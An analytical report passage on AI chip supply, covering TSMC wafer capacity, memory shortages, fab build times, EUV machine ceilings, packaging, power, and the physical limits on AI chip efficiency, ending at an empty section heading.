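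Firms that cannot get enough N3 wafers can keep selling their existing products, which leaves them with an ageing product, or move early to N2, which means redesigning a chip for a newer process. PC makers face a further problem because AI companies have begun to buy many more central processors. The Economist cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks, need about one central processor per GPU, compared with one for every twelve GPUs in chatbot systems.

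The memory shortage can free logic wafers. When higher memory prices reduce phone sales, phone makers order fewer processors, and TSMC can offer their N3 wafers to AI firms. Those firms then need more HBM for the new chips, which takes more wafers from ordinary DRAM and raises phone prices again. Memory makers have probably already planned for weaker phone sales. Samsung's managers have repeatedly mentioned weak consumer demand, and Chiam and colleagues believe its production plans allow for a fall of 10 to 15 per cent. A decline of that size would therefore release little memory beyond what AI firms already expect.

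## How fast can new chip-making capacity be added?

A new fab starts producing chips two to three years after a chip maker decides to build it. The chip shortage of 2026 therefore results partly from decisions made in 2023 and 2024, and most of the money firms are spending on fabs now will produce chips in 2028 and 2029. Packaging plants open sooner. The supply of EUV machines will probably limit growth in advanced capacity to roughly 20 per cent a year for the rest of the decade. That is twice the rate assumed in the earlier worked examples, but far below the 80 per cent a year at which AI's use of wafers has been growing.

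### From the decision to the first good wafers

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, gave investors the two-to-three-year figure in January 2026, in remarks quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. He expected that year's spending to add almost nothing to output in 2026 and a little in 2027, with most of the effect coming in 2028 and 2029. These times are for building another fab for a process that already works. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a new process such as A14, building capacity for it and bringing it to full production now takes five to seven years.

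The first step in adding capacity is building the fab. Dust ruins chips, so a fab's cleanroom replaces all its air every three seconds, according to Dylan Patel in the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, the research firm that produced the N3 estimates in the previous section. He considers cleanroom space the tightest constraint in 2026 and 2027, because manufacturers have nowhere to put more machines even when they can get them. Data centres can be built faster, and Amazon has finished some in as little as eight months.

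The machines have long lead times of their own. ASML assembles and tests each EUV machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer, then rebuilds and tests it there. Patel says this takes many months. Chip makers also have to order early. ASML is already taking orders for 2028, and some customers have asked about 2029 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

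Engineers then have to qualify the new line, which means running test wafers and adjusting the machines until the chips match those from existing fabs. TSMC's second fab in Arizona gives an idea of how long installation and qualification take. The market research firm TrendForce reported in April 2026 that the building was finished. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's latest earnings call, TSMC was still installing machines in October and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, more than a year after the building was finished.

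The last step is to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. This is slow because, although tests along the way give early hints, engineers have to wait months to see how a change has affected finished chips. A wafer spends about 12 weeks in a fab on average, and 14 to 20 weeks on advanced processes, according to a 2021 industry estimate cited in *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026). TSMC began volume production on its N2 process in late 2025, and N2 still accounted for only 3 per cent of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

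Making advanced chips requires a manufacturing process as well as a cleanroom and machines. Elon Musk plans a fab called Terafab and has said he wants a plant that makes a million wafers a month, more than any fab makes today. Patel thinks Musk could build the cleanroom in a year or two but could not quickly develop a process to run in it. In October, TSMC was discussing Terafab with the project's backers, and Wei insisted that TSMC operate any shared plant.

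### What chip makers plan to add

TSMC does not normally add capacity to a node that has reached its target, but it has made an exception for N3 because of AI demand. In July 2026, it was planning three new N3 fabs, and in October it added a fourth to the plan. The table combines TSMC's announcements with Patel's estimate for memory.

| Capacity | Plan | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| N3, Tainan (Taiwan) | New fab | First half of 2027 |
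| N3, Arizona | Second fab on the site | Third quarter of 2027 |
| N3, Tainan | A further fab | First half of 2028 |
| N3, Japan | Second fab on the site | 2028 |
| N2 and its variants | Yearly capacity to double | During 2027 |
| Memory | First substantial new fabs | Late 2027 or 2028 |

The N2 figure comes from a Taiwanese magazine article, *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026), which also reports that TSMC is building nearly 20 fabs worldwide. 张 quotes Wei as saying nearly 25 projects, but both sources give the same breakdown of 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next several years. TSMC's July statement shows that the 13 include packaging plants, so the total overstates the number of new wafer fabs.

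In July, TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, which Wei said would probably pay for at least four more plants. When an analyst asked about the schedule, he said it would depend on the market. Such announcements are therefore weaker evidence of future supply than fabs that are already installing machines.

TSMC has some quicker options. It is moving machines from N5 lines to N3, getting more wafers out of existing fabs, and letting its N7, N5 and N3 lines support one another. Converting N5 lines gives better chips but adds no wafer area, and it takes capacity from the N5 family, which is used to make Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The gain for AI is therefore smaller than the growth in N3 output.

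Memory makers are further behind. Patel says they built no new fabs for three to four years because prices were low and they lost money in 2023. Long prompts and long chains of reasoning then sharply increased the memory that AI systems need. Prices took about a year to rise in response, and manufacturers took another three to six months to start building. In the meantime, they are getting more capacity from existing sites, and Micron has bought a fab in Taiwan that made older kinds of chips.

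Equipment sales suggest that memory makers are now expanding capacity. ASML expects its sales to them to rise by about 75 per cent in 2026, and those sales made up 46 per cent of its equipment revenue in the third quarter. If the new fabs open when Patel expects, memory will stay scarce through most of 2027.

### Why packaging grows faster

CoWoS packaging capacity has grown far faster than capacity on established wafer lines. Patel says this is because joining finished chips together is much simpler than making them. An N3 wafer goes through thousands of steps and about 70 rounds of lithography, some 20 of them with EUV. The wiring on an interposer is far coarser than the wiring on a chip, so a packaging plant does not have to wait for EUV machines.

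Packaging capacity is also much cheaper to add. TSMC is spending 70 to 80 per cent of its 2026 budget of $60 billion to $64 billion on advanced processes, or $42 billion to $51 billion. Packaging, testing, mask making and some other items together get 10 to 20 per cent, or $6 billion to $13 billion. A company that overestimates demand for packaging therefore loses less money.

In October, TSMC's finance chief promised to "ensure sufficient CoWoS capacity", according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). He gave no number of wafers. Because packages are getting bigger, the number of packages would grow more slowly than the number of wafers. TSMC now makes CoWoS packages with 5.5 times the area of the reticle limit (26 by 33 millimetres) and plans a version with 14 times the area for 2028. A standard 300-millimetre wafer fits at most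 14 of the current packages or five of the larger ones. Each larger package would hold more processor dies and memory, however, so the computing power per packaging wafer need not fall.

### How many AI chips can the EUV machines make?

Patel expects the constraint to move to ASML by 2028 or 2029. He estimates that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems, enough to fill a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, requires 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. At 20 EUV passes each, the N3 wafers need 1.1 million passes, and he estimates about 2 million for all three kinds of wafer.

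He assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time:

*passes per machine per year: 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000*

*machines per gigawatt: 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4*

Patel rounds this up to 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt. Chip makers own 250 to 300 of these machines, and he expects ASML to deliver 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to roughly 700, which could make enough chips for 200 gigawatts of new data centres each year. Sam Altman's goal of a gigawatt a week would take about a quarter of that capacity.

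The arithmetic is sound, but several of the assumptions matter a great deal:

| Machines | Wafers per hour | AI's share | Ceiling, gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 (Patel) | 75 | 100% | 210 |
| 600 (those delivered before 2030) | 75 | 100% | 180 |
| 755 (ASML's latest plans) | 75 | 100% | 220 |
| 700 | 75 | 50% | 100 |
| 700 | 115 | 100% | 320 |
| 700 | 230 | 100% | 630 |

Patel counts machines that ASML will deliver during 2030, most of which could not contribute to that year's chips. He also says that AI will not get all the capacity. If half goes to phones, PCs and other products, the ceiling falls to about 100 gigawatts.

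ASML has raised its plans since the interview. It now expects to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025, and intends to expand capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028. It thinks even this will not satisfy demand and is looking for ways to make more in 2028. Tom's Hardware calculates that the planned expansion would allow about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML would then pass Patel's figure for annual output in 2030 two years early. If output then stayed at 110 a year, the world would have about 755 machines by the end of 2030, only 8 per cent more than he assumed.

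The speed of the machines could make far more difference. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure, and its next model, due in early 2027, at 260. If every machine ran at 230, the ceiling would be about 630 gigawatts.

Patel's figure of 75 nevertheless looks reasonable for the machines now in use. At the rated 230 wafers an hour, about 275 machines could make 500 million passes a year. The 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers that Epoch AI estimates for 2025 would need at most 70 million of those passes. By Patel's figures, each memory wafer needs four or five passes, so the remaining 430 million would be enough for over 90 million memory wafers, several times what the world makes. Real machines must therefore run well below the rated speed or stand idle much of the time. Older machines are slower, and fabs often expose wafers for longer than the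 rating assumes.

New machines should outperform the old ones, and ASML sells upgrades that speed up machines already in fabs. Patel deliberately left these improvements out to keep the calculation simple. His 200 gigawatts is therefore better read as a rough estimate than as a hard ceiling, and it is more likely too low than too high for what the machines could produce if they were all used for AI.

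Chip makers could also get around the limit by using older fabs, which can produce 7-nanometre chips without EUV. Patel thinks AI firms might turn to these fabs if computing becomes valuable enough, but he doubts they would do so on a large scale. Each older chip does less work, so a model has to be spread over more of them, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one.

The growth rate may be more useful than the ceiling. Going from 275 machines to 700 in five years is an increase of about 20 per cent a year, or 22 per cent under ASML's newer plans. Faster machines would make capacity grow more quickly, while processes that need more EUV passes per wafer would slow its growth. Since ASML expects to sell every machine it can make through 2028, total advanced capacity can hardly grow nearly as fast as AI's wafer use has recently.

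### Are there enough skilled people?

The long-run limit could be skilled people rather than machines. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, a 2025 workshop paper, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt identify a shortage of skilled people as the bottleneck. They conclude that growth in manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to bring cumulative computing capacity above 10^36 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) by 2034.

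This limit is very high. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 6 × 10^29 in a year. If the stock kept tripling every year, AI chips could perform about 6 × 10^33 operations from 2026 to 2034, less than a hundredth of the limit. The stock would have to grow nearly sixfold every year to reach the limit of 10^36. The finding is evidence against scenarios in which chip production grows explosively, but not evidence that a labour shortage will stop the recent trend before 2034. Negele and colleagues think a significant expansion from current levels is plausible.

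A shortage of certain specialists could still hold up production much sooner. Each EUV machine needs about 18 precise mirrors and lenses, made mainly by the German firm Carl Zeiss. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there work on them, and says nobody can train replacements quickly. Ordinary construction work is easier to staff. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* notes that a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Texas employed over 5,000 people. A naive extrapolation gives 417,000 workers for 100 gigawatts. The United States has 8 million construction workers, and higher pay could draw many of them to data centres, at least for a few years.

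### Why suppliers expand cautiously

TSMC cut its capital spending in both 2023 and 2024, just as ChatGPT set off the AI boom. Stratechery, a business newsletter, blames the cuts for the later shortage but considers the caution rational, because a foundry's costs hardly fall when customers stop ordering. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that investing carelessly would be a "big disaster". He had spent months questioning his customers and their customers.

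Firms further up the supply chain, which make turbines, transformers and electrical switchgear, have even more reason to hesitate. Their margins are so low that a new factory pays off only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years. Many have been through gluts before. In the early 2000s, gas turbine makers expanded massively because they expected electricity demand to soar. Demand then collapsed, which nearly bankrupted some of them.

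Caution also builds up along the supply chain. In Patel's account, AI companies know how much computing they want, Nvidia plans for slightly less, and each supplier behind it plans for even less. So ASML and Zeiss can believe they are expanding boldly while falling far short of what the AI companies want.

A Dwarkesh Podcast post replies that AI firms could pay suppliers to take the risk. One year of Nvidia's earnings would cover three years of TSMC's capital spending. The post calls this gap a "fab capex overhang". Like the overhang Andy Jones found in 2020, it is one of money rather than factories. Patel's figures show the same imbalance. The three and a half EUV machines needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre that houses the chips costs about $50 billion.

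The case is similar for turbines. The three largest manufacturers expect to sell about 100 gigawatts of gas turbines over five years for $100 billion. If AI firms paid twice as much, the extra $100 billion would cover those manufacturers' capital spending for 20 years at the current rate. Power generation would still be only about 14 per cent of the cost of a data centre, up from 7 per cent.

Buyers have started to do something like this. According to Patel, Nvidia secured its large share of N3 capacity by committing early to orders it could not cancel, and chip designers are negotiating three-year contracts with memory makers. TSMC also raised its 2026 budget in July, to about 50 per cent more than it spent in 2025, and Wei said in October that he did not intend to leave business to competitors. Stratechery argues that TSMC would invest still more if Samsung or Intel became a serious rival,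 but customers hesitate to move their chips to a less proven supplier.

Offering suppliers more money mainly gets them to decide to build sooner. The fab itself still takes two years or more, so a premium paid in late 2026 can add little supply before 2028. A buyer who pays for a new fab also needs a guaranteed share of its output, or competitors will benefit from the investment. The argument that buyers can pay for more capacity is therefore convincing for supply at the end of the decade, but not for the shortage of the next two years.

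### Could electricity run out first?

Data-centre developers can work around a shortage of grid power, but nobody has a comparable substitute for an advanced fab. Electricity was a serious bottleneck in 2025, and connecting a large new power source to the US grid can take more than five years. But developers can generate power on site with gas turbines, or agree to use less at times of peak demand. A Duke University study cited by Dwarkesh Podcast found that the US grid could accommodate 76 gigawatts of data centres if they reduced their load for about 22 hours a year.

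Wei said in January that his customers had planned their power supply years earlier and now saw TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck. Customers who want more wafers have a reason to say this, but Patel also expects chips to be the tighter constraint for the rest of the decade. Power could become the tighter constraint if chip output approached his EUV ceiling. The large turbine makers expect to supply only about 20 gigawatts a year, a tenth of what 200 gigawatts of new AI chips would need, so most of the power would have to come from other sources or new turbine factories.

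### Can AI speed up the factories?

AI and faster computers have greatly sped up some of the work around chip manufacturing but have had much less effect on the manufacturing itself. Wang cites a report by Nvidia, TSMC and the software company Synopsys that they accelerated certain mask calculations 40- to 60-fold. These calculations determine the pattern a mask needs to print the right shapes on the wafer. Engineers do them before production starts, so finishing them sooner does not make a lithography machine expose more wafers per hour.

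Wang cites an industry analysis that links AI to 3 to 5 per cent higher throughput for the fabs' own equipment in selected applications. Both figures come from companies or industry analysts, and neither measures how much sooner a fab delivers finished chips. Improving a machine may not increase the fab's wafer output if that machine is not the bottleneck.

Even a 5 per cent increase in output across the world's advanced logic lines would add about 170,000 wafers a year, roughly enough for three gigawatts of Rubin systems, without the wait for a new building. But unless engineers kept finding similar gains, this would be a one-time increase, equal to about three months of growth at 20 per cent a year.

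Wang expects AI to save more time in chip design than in fabrication. He cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14 per cent of chip projects worked on the first attempt and 75 per cent ran late. Each failed attempt requires another round of wafers from the fab, so catching more errors beforehand could save months. In his illustrative scenarios for the next three to five years, a complete chip project takes 14 to 50 per cent less time, but the fabrication stage takes at most 9 per cent less. He chose the inputs himself and does not present them as forecasts. They do reflect a real difference, since a computer can check many designs at once, while each wafer has to go through its manufacturing steps in order.

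## How much improvement is left inside the chip before physical limits bind?

AI chips have little left to gain from switching to the best existing manufacturing process. Most are only about one generation behind it, whereas the first dedicated Bitcoin-mining chips were about four behind. Most of the gains since 2016 came from design changes, such as calculating with shorter numbers, and several of these are close to their limits. A 2023 estimate implies that silicon technology still has room to improve the energy efficiency of AI chips more than a hundredfold, although engineers may need decades to get there.

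### Nvidia's thousandfold claim

Nvidia says that the speed of a single GPU at running AI models rose a thousandfold in ten years. People call this trend Huang's law, after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The claim compares the H100 of 2022 with the K20X, a chip from Nvidia's 2012 generation, according to HotHardware's *You've Heard Of Moore's Law For CPUs*. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, split the gain into four factors in a 2023 talk. The figures come from Merritt, in *Heeding Huang’s Law*, a post on Nvidia's own blog:

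| Source of the gain | Nvidia's factor | Part of total gain (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter and simpler numbers | 16 | 40% |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5 | 37% |
| Newer manufacturing processes (28 nm to 5 nm) | 2.5 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | 10% |

The factor for newer processes probably understates what they contributed. An instruction that does more work at once needs more circuits, and newer processes supplied the transistors for them. Epoch AI's model of 1,948 GPUs gives nearly the opposite result, with transistor size and the number of cores explaining almost all the progress. But it covers only ordinary 32-bit calculations, so it leaves out most of what Dally credits to design.

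Nvidia later made a similar claim for a shorter period, from the P100 of 2016 to the B200 of 2024. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) object in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the claim compares different kinds of arithmetic. The P100's figure is 19 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, while the B200's is 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip half of the operations.

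Speed usually doubles when the length of the numbers halves, so a rough correction is possible:

*20,000 ÷ 2 (no skipping) ÷ 4 (16-bit instead of 4-bit) = 2,500 trillion operations a second*

The B200 is about 130 times as fast as the P100, or 66 times as fast for each of its two dies. The P100 was the last of these chips before Nvidia introduced special units for AI arithmetic, so the comparison starts just before a large jump in speed.

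Longer series show slower growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, covers AI chips more broadly. Epoch AI also estimates how fast chips would have improved without special units or shorter numbers:

| Measure | Growth per year | Growth over eight years at that rate |
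|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's claim, P100 to B200 | 2.4-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Fastest Nvidia GPU of each year, 16-bit | 1.69-fold | 66-fold |
| All Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 1.62-fold | 48-fold |
| AI chips from several makers, 16-bit | 1.36-fold | 12-fold |
| Raw operations, without special units or shorter numbers | 1.20-fold | 4-fold |

Del Sozzo and colleagues find a higher rate of improvement than Rahman, partly because they count ordinary and special units as one series. They combine the two because both must share the space on the chip. Their rate better describes the improvement Nvidia's customers received, but the lower rates are a better guide to the future because Nvidia can introduce special units only once.

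Gains in the most recent generation came from few sources. The B300 of 2025 can do 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, about seven times what the H100 can do with 8-bit numbers, the shortest it handles well:

*7 ≈ 2 (two dies instead of one) × 1.14 (8-bit speed of each die) × 3.1 (4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit)*

Each die became only about 14 per cent faster at the same kind of arithmetic in three years. Both chips use processes from the N5 family, so newer transistors could add little speed.

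### Shorter numbers, matrix units and sparsity

Computers store numbers as strings of bits. A simple multiplier multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, much as a person does on paper, so it needs about four times as many transistors when the numbers are twice as long. Going from 32 bits to 8 would shrink it 16-fold, which may be where Dally's factor of 16 comes from. The gain is usually smaller because the chip also has to store and move the numbers, and halving their length only halves the number of bits to store and move.

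Neural networks tolerate short numbers because small rounding errors in millions of calculations mostly do not change the answer. But shorter numbers lose accuracy, and converting a model to them takes work. From 4 bits, designers can halve the length only twice more, to 2 bits and then 1. Since each halving usually doubles performance, this would give at most another fourfold gain, and only if models still worked at that precision.

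Matrix units save work differently, by doing more arithmetic per instruction. Most AI calculation consists of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices, and adding up the results. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. Nvidia introduced its matrix units, called Tensor Cores, in 2017. Each of the first ones did 64 multiplications and 64 additions per tick, so the chip used much less of its energy on fetching and decoding instructions. At 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's fastest chip that year was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's, which had no matrix units yet.

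*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much more such specialisation could achieve. It divides the H100's 80 billion transistors by the number of 16-bit operations the chip does per clock cycle, which gives about 148,000 transistors per operation. If only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, the figure falls to about 49,000, still roughly ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier might need. Much of the surplus goes on control circuits and on-chip memory, which any useful processor needs, so better design probably has well under a tenfold gain left.

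Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Since 2020, Nvidia's matrix units have been able to do this if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. That doubles the peak speed, but only for models that developers have adapted to the pattern. Skipping three numbers in four would double it again. Dally expects further gains from sparsity, but a model's answers get worse if too many of its numbers are set to zero.

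Nvidia has also made room for AI by removing circuits used in scientific computing, much as AI firms have taken wafers from phone makers. Weather models and other simulations often need 64-bit numbers, which AI does not need. Nvidia's 64-bit performance peaked with the H100 and then fell. By 2025, AMD's fastest GPU was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia can gain little more this way, because it has already removed most of the 64-bit units. It is also unclear how much Nvidia gained, since AMD's chip was also 12 per cent faster at 16-bit arithmetic.

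### Larger dies and more power

Dies cannot get much larger. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres and the reticle limit is 858, so the largest possible die would be only 5 per cent bigger.

Fewer manufacturing defects could add a little more. The H100's full design has 18,432 ordinary cores, but Nvidia sells it with at most 16,896 switched on so that chips with some faulty cores can still be used. Eliminating defects would therefore give each chip at most 9 per cent more working cores.

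The power rating of Nvidia's fastest GPU rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025, or 8.6 per cent a year. On a logarithmic scale, higher power accounts for about 16 per cent of the growth in 16-bit speed, and better performance per watt accounts for the rest.

A chip's power has no fixed ceiling, but engineers have to remove the heat. Recent increases in power have mostly come from using more silicon. The H100 gives off about 86 watts per square centimetre of die. If the B300's two dies are both at the reticle limit, it gives off about 64. These figures are rough because the power ratings include the memory stacks.

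### How far AI chips lag behind phone chips

TSMC began selling N3 wafers in 2023, mainly for phones and PCs. According to Chiam and colleagues, the main families of AI chips are moving to N3 in 2026. Google's TPUs and AMD's MI350X moved somewhat earlier, and Nvidia is moving with Rubin, about three years after Apple's phone processors did.

Part of this delay was never usable slack, because the first version of N3 had yield problems and cost too much for the extra density it offered. Most customers waited for a simpler version with fewer EUV layers. Low yields also hurt AI chips more than phone chips, because AI chips have larger dies, which are more likely to contain a defect.

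Nvidia's lag in adopting N3 left a gain of between 1.2-fold and twofold available. N3 fits roughly 1.4 times as many transistors into the same area as the process Nvidia uses for Blackwell. If more efficient transistors also let the clock run up to 1.4 times as fast, performance per area could as much as double. Dally's figures suggest a smaller gain of about 1.2-fold per generation, based on a factor of 2.5 over the nearly five generations from 28 nm to 5 nm.

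Most AI chips will still be behind the leading process after they move to N3, because TSMC is already producing N2 chips in volume. Nvidia's Rubin, for example, will be one generation behind. AMD will be an exception, since it is making the main processor dies of its MI400 on N2. To close the gap, Nvidia would have to adopt new processes sooner after they appear.

If the lag is constant or zero, gains of 1.2-fold to twofold per two-year generation amount to 10 to 41 per cent a year. By the rough estimate given earlier, computing power per wafer has grown by about 81 per cent a year since 2022. Design would have to supply the difference, and many of the large gains from design are already in use. Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that the trends they measured will continue at the same rates, because many of the improvements came from short-term solutions.

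The cost per transistor also stopped falling at the 28 nm node in 2011 and has since risen, according to an industry estimate cited by the magazine Asterisk. A company that moves to a newer node now pays more for each transistor in return for higher density and lower energy use. This is worthwhile for AI chips, which sell for tens of thousands of dollars, but makers of cheaper products have a reason to stay on older nodes.

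### Joining several dies in one package

Nvidia put two GPU dies on one board as early as the 2010s, but the link between them was slow. With Blackwell's much faster link, the reticle limit no longer caps the size of a processor. Splitting a processor into smaller dies can also raise yields, because a defect then ruins less silicon. But joining dies does not by itself give more computing power per wafer.

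Package size is also limited. The largest square that fits on a 300-millimetre wafer is about 52 times the reticle limit, so packages cut from such wafers could grow to less than four times the size TSMC plans for 2028. Warping may stop their growth sooner, because silicon and the material under it expand by different amounts when heated. A larger package bends more, which can break the connections.

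Each added die also adds heat. A package with eight dies like those in the B300 would give off about 4.4 kilowatts, which the cooling system would have to remove from an area not much larger than a hand. Stacking dies makes this harder, because heat from the middle of the stack has to pass through the other layers. Memory is especially sensitive to heat. Asterisk reported that it might be infeasible to stack more than 12 layers, and Google and Amazon are now moving from 8 layers to 12.

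Moving data may be the tightest of these limits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 530 operations. Sending a bit to another chip typically takes 1 to 10 picojoules. At that rate, moving 10 terabytes a second between the dies of Nvidia's Blackwell would take 80 to 800 watts, so Nvidia's link must use 1 picojoule per bit or less.

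Larger packages make this worse. Doubling a package's width and length makes room for four times as many processors but only doubles the length of its edge. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, notes that the edge or surface of a chip limits its outside connections. Computing speed has already grown faster than memory bandwidth. In Nvidia's fastest GPUs, the number of 16-bit operations per byte of memory bandwidth has risen by 30 per cent a year, so more programs leave the processor waiting for data.

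This "memory wall" is real, but forecasts based on it have been too pessimistic. When GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, Asterisk described a scenario in which memory bandwidth kept growing at its historical rate, given as 30-fold in 20 years, or 19 per cent a year. In that scenario, training runs could use only three times as much computing by 2030, and GPT-5 would not appear until 2040. OpenAI released a model of that name in August 2025. Memory bandwidth on the fastest Nvidia GPUs has grown by about 30 per cent a year, helped by HBM, and AI companies also connected far more GPUs to one another.

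### What limits silicon itself

Other designs can avoid many of the limits described so far. But limits of silicon technology apply to any chip that computes with ordinary transistors, and limits of physics apply to any machine.

Process names make transistors sound closer to the size of atoms than they are. On a "3 nm" process, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected that this distance would shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If everything else on the chip shrank in proportion, density would increase by a factor of just 1.6.

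Some parts of a transistor are already only a few atoms thick. As they get thinner, electrons leak through them by quantum tunnelling, and heat can randomly switch a very small transistor on or off. Asterisk cites a 2015 estimate that heat makes silicon gates shorter than 4 to 5 nanometres unreliable. Other materials could allow shorter gates. Researchers at Tsinghua University have reported a 0.34-nanometre gate, but only in a single laboratory transistor.

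Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing information. In 1961, Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A real switch needs 10 to 100 times as much to keep thermal noise from flipping it too often.

Ho and colleagues added the cost of wires to work out how efficient silicon chips could become:

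*energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)*

They chose a plausible range for each quantity, such as 30 to 3,000 switches for a 4-bit operation. In the middle of these ranges, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Most earlier estimates ignored wires, so they understated the energy use by about half.

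Wires are hard to improve. Making them thinner increases their resistance, which slows the signal, and spacing them further apart makes the chip larger. Their capacitance per metre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Markov reported that in 2014, 50 to 80 per cent of the logic gates in fast chips did no calculation and only boosted signals along the wires.

Lowering the voltage offers more room for improvement. The energy lost in a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would reduce it 12-fold. The theoretical minimum is about 0.036 volts, but leakage makes anything much below 0.2 wasteful. Transistors also switch more slowly at low voltage, so a chip would need many more of them, and therefore more wafer area, to do the same work per second.

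Distance also limits how much a computer can gain from working in parallel. On a flat chip, a signal can reach at most about *t*² processing units in *t* steps, and each unit can do *t* steps of work in that time. If one answer depends on *T* steps of work in total, *t*³ must be at least about *T*. A trillion steps of work therefore take at least about 10,000 steps of time, however large the chip is. In a three-dimensional stack, the exponent is 4 and the minimum falls to about 1,000. Markov considers this one of the few reasonably tight limits, and calls the gain from stacking significant but not dramatic. That gain also requires an unlimited number of layers, whereas the stacked chips of 2014 had two or three.

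### How earlier forecasts have held up

Markov gives examples of limits that engineers got round. Light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres should not have been able to print features smaller than about 69 nanometres, but chip makers distorted the masks to correct the blur and used the same light down to the 14 nm node. Forecasters have also been too optimistic. The industry's roadmap once expected 10-gigahertz processors at the 45 nm node, but they ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

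He also shows that the loosest limits are a poor guide to real chips. Calculations from basic constants such as the speed of light suggested Moore's law could last another 150 or even 600 years, but the industry's consensus in 2014 was 10 to 20 years, or until some time between 2024 and 2034. By late 2026, TSMC was making N2 chips and developing the next nodes, so the earliest of those dates was too pessimistic, at least for density.

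In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu forecast in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* that GPU progress would stop between 2027 and 2035. In their model, transistors stop shrinking in about 2030. Designers then add more cores until about 2033 by using fewer transistors for each. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu expected GPUs to reach between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations a second on 32-bit numbers.

It is too early to test the dates, but the H100 was already close to the predicted ceiling in 2022:

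*16,896 cores × 2 operations per tick × 1.83 billion ticks a second ≈ 6 × 10¹³*

That leaves room for a 1.6-fold to 16-fold gain. However, the forecast covers only one design, without stacked dies or the matrix units that the H100 uses to do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It also uses process names as a measure of transistor size and sets the limit at about 0.7 nanometres. The numbers in those names have fallen much faster than the distance between gates, so transistors in a "0.7 nm" process may still be larger than an atom. In the data used for the forecast, the names tracked the smallest dimension of transistors well, but there was little data on modern transistors.

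Ho and colleagues forecast the limit for silicon technology as a whole. Their central estimate is a maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of the H100 after adjusting for the length of the numbers. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, giving a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. It excludes computers that use light instead of electric charge, and reversible circuits, which avoid Landauer's limit by not erasing information. Even if each operation erased 30 bits, Landauer's limit would allow about 2,500 times as many operations per joule as their central estimate.

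Since then, efficiency has improved only slowly. The B300 does about 1.45 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100, a gain of 13 per cent a year, which leaves room for about a 140-fold improvement before the ceiling. The long-run trend is much faster, at 40 per cent a year, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. At that rate, chips would reach the ceiling in about 2040, but at 13 per cent they would take until about 2065. The recent rate may be unusually low, because both chips use the same family of processes, and Rubin's move to N3 should raise it. But if it does not rise much, slow progress will limit AI chips long before they reach the ceiling.

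## What happens to AI progress when the spare capacity is used up?

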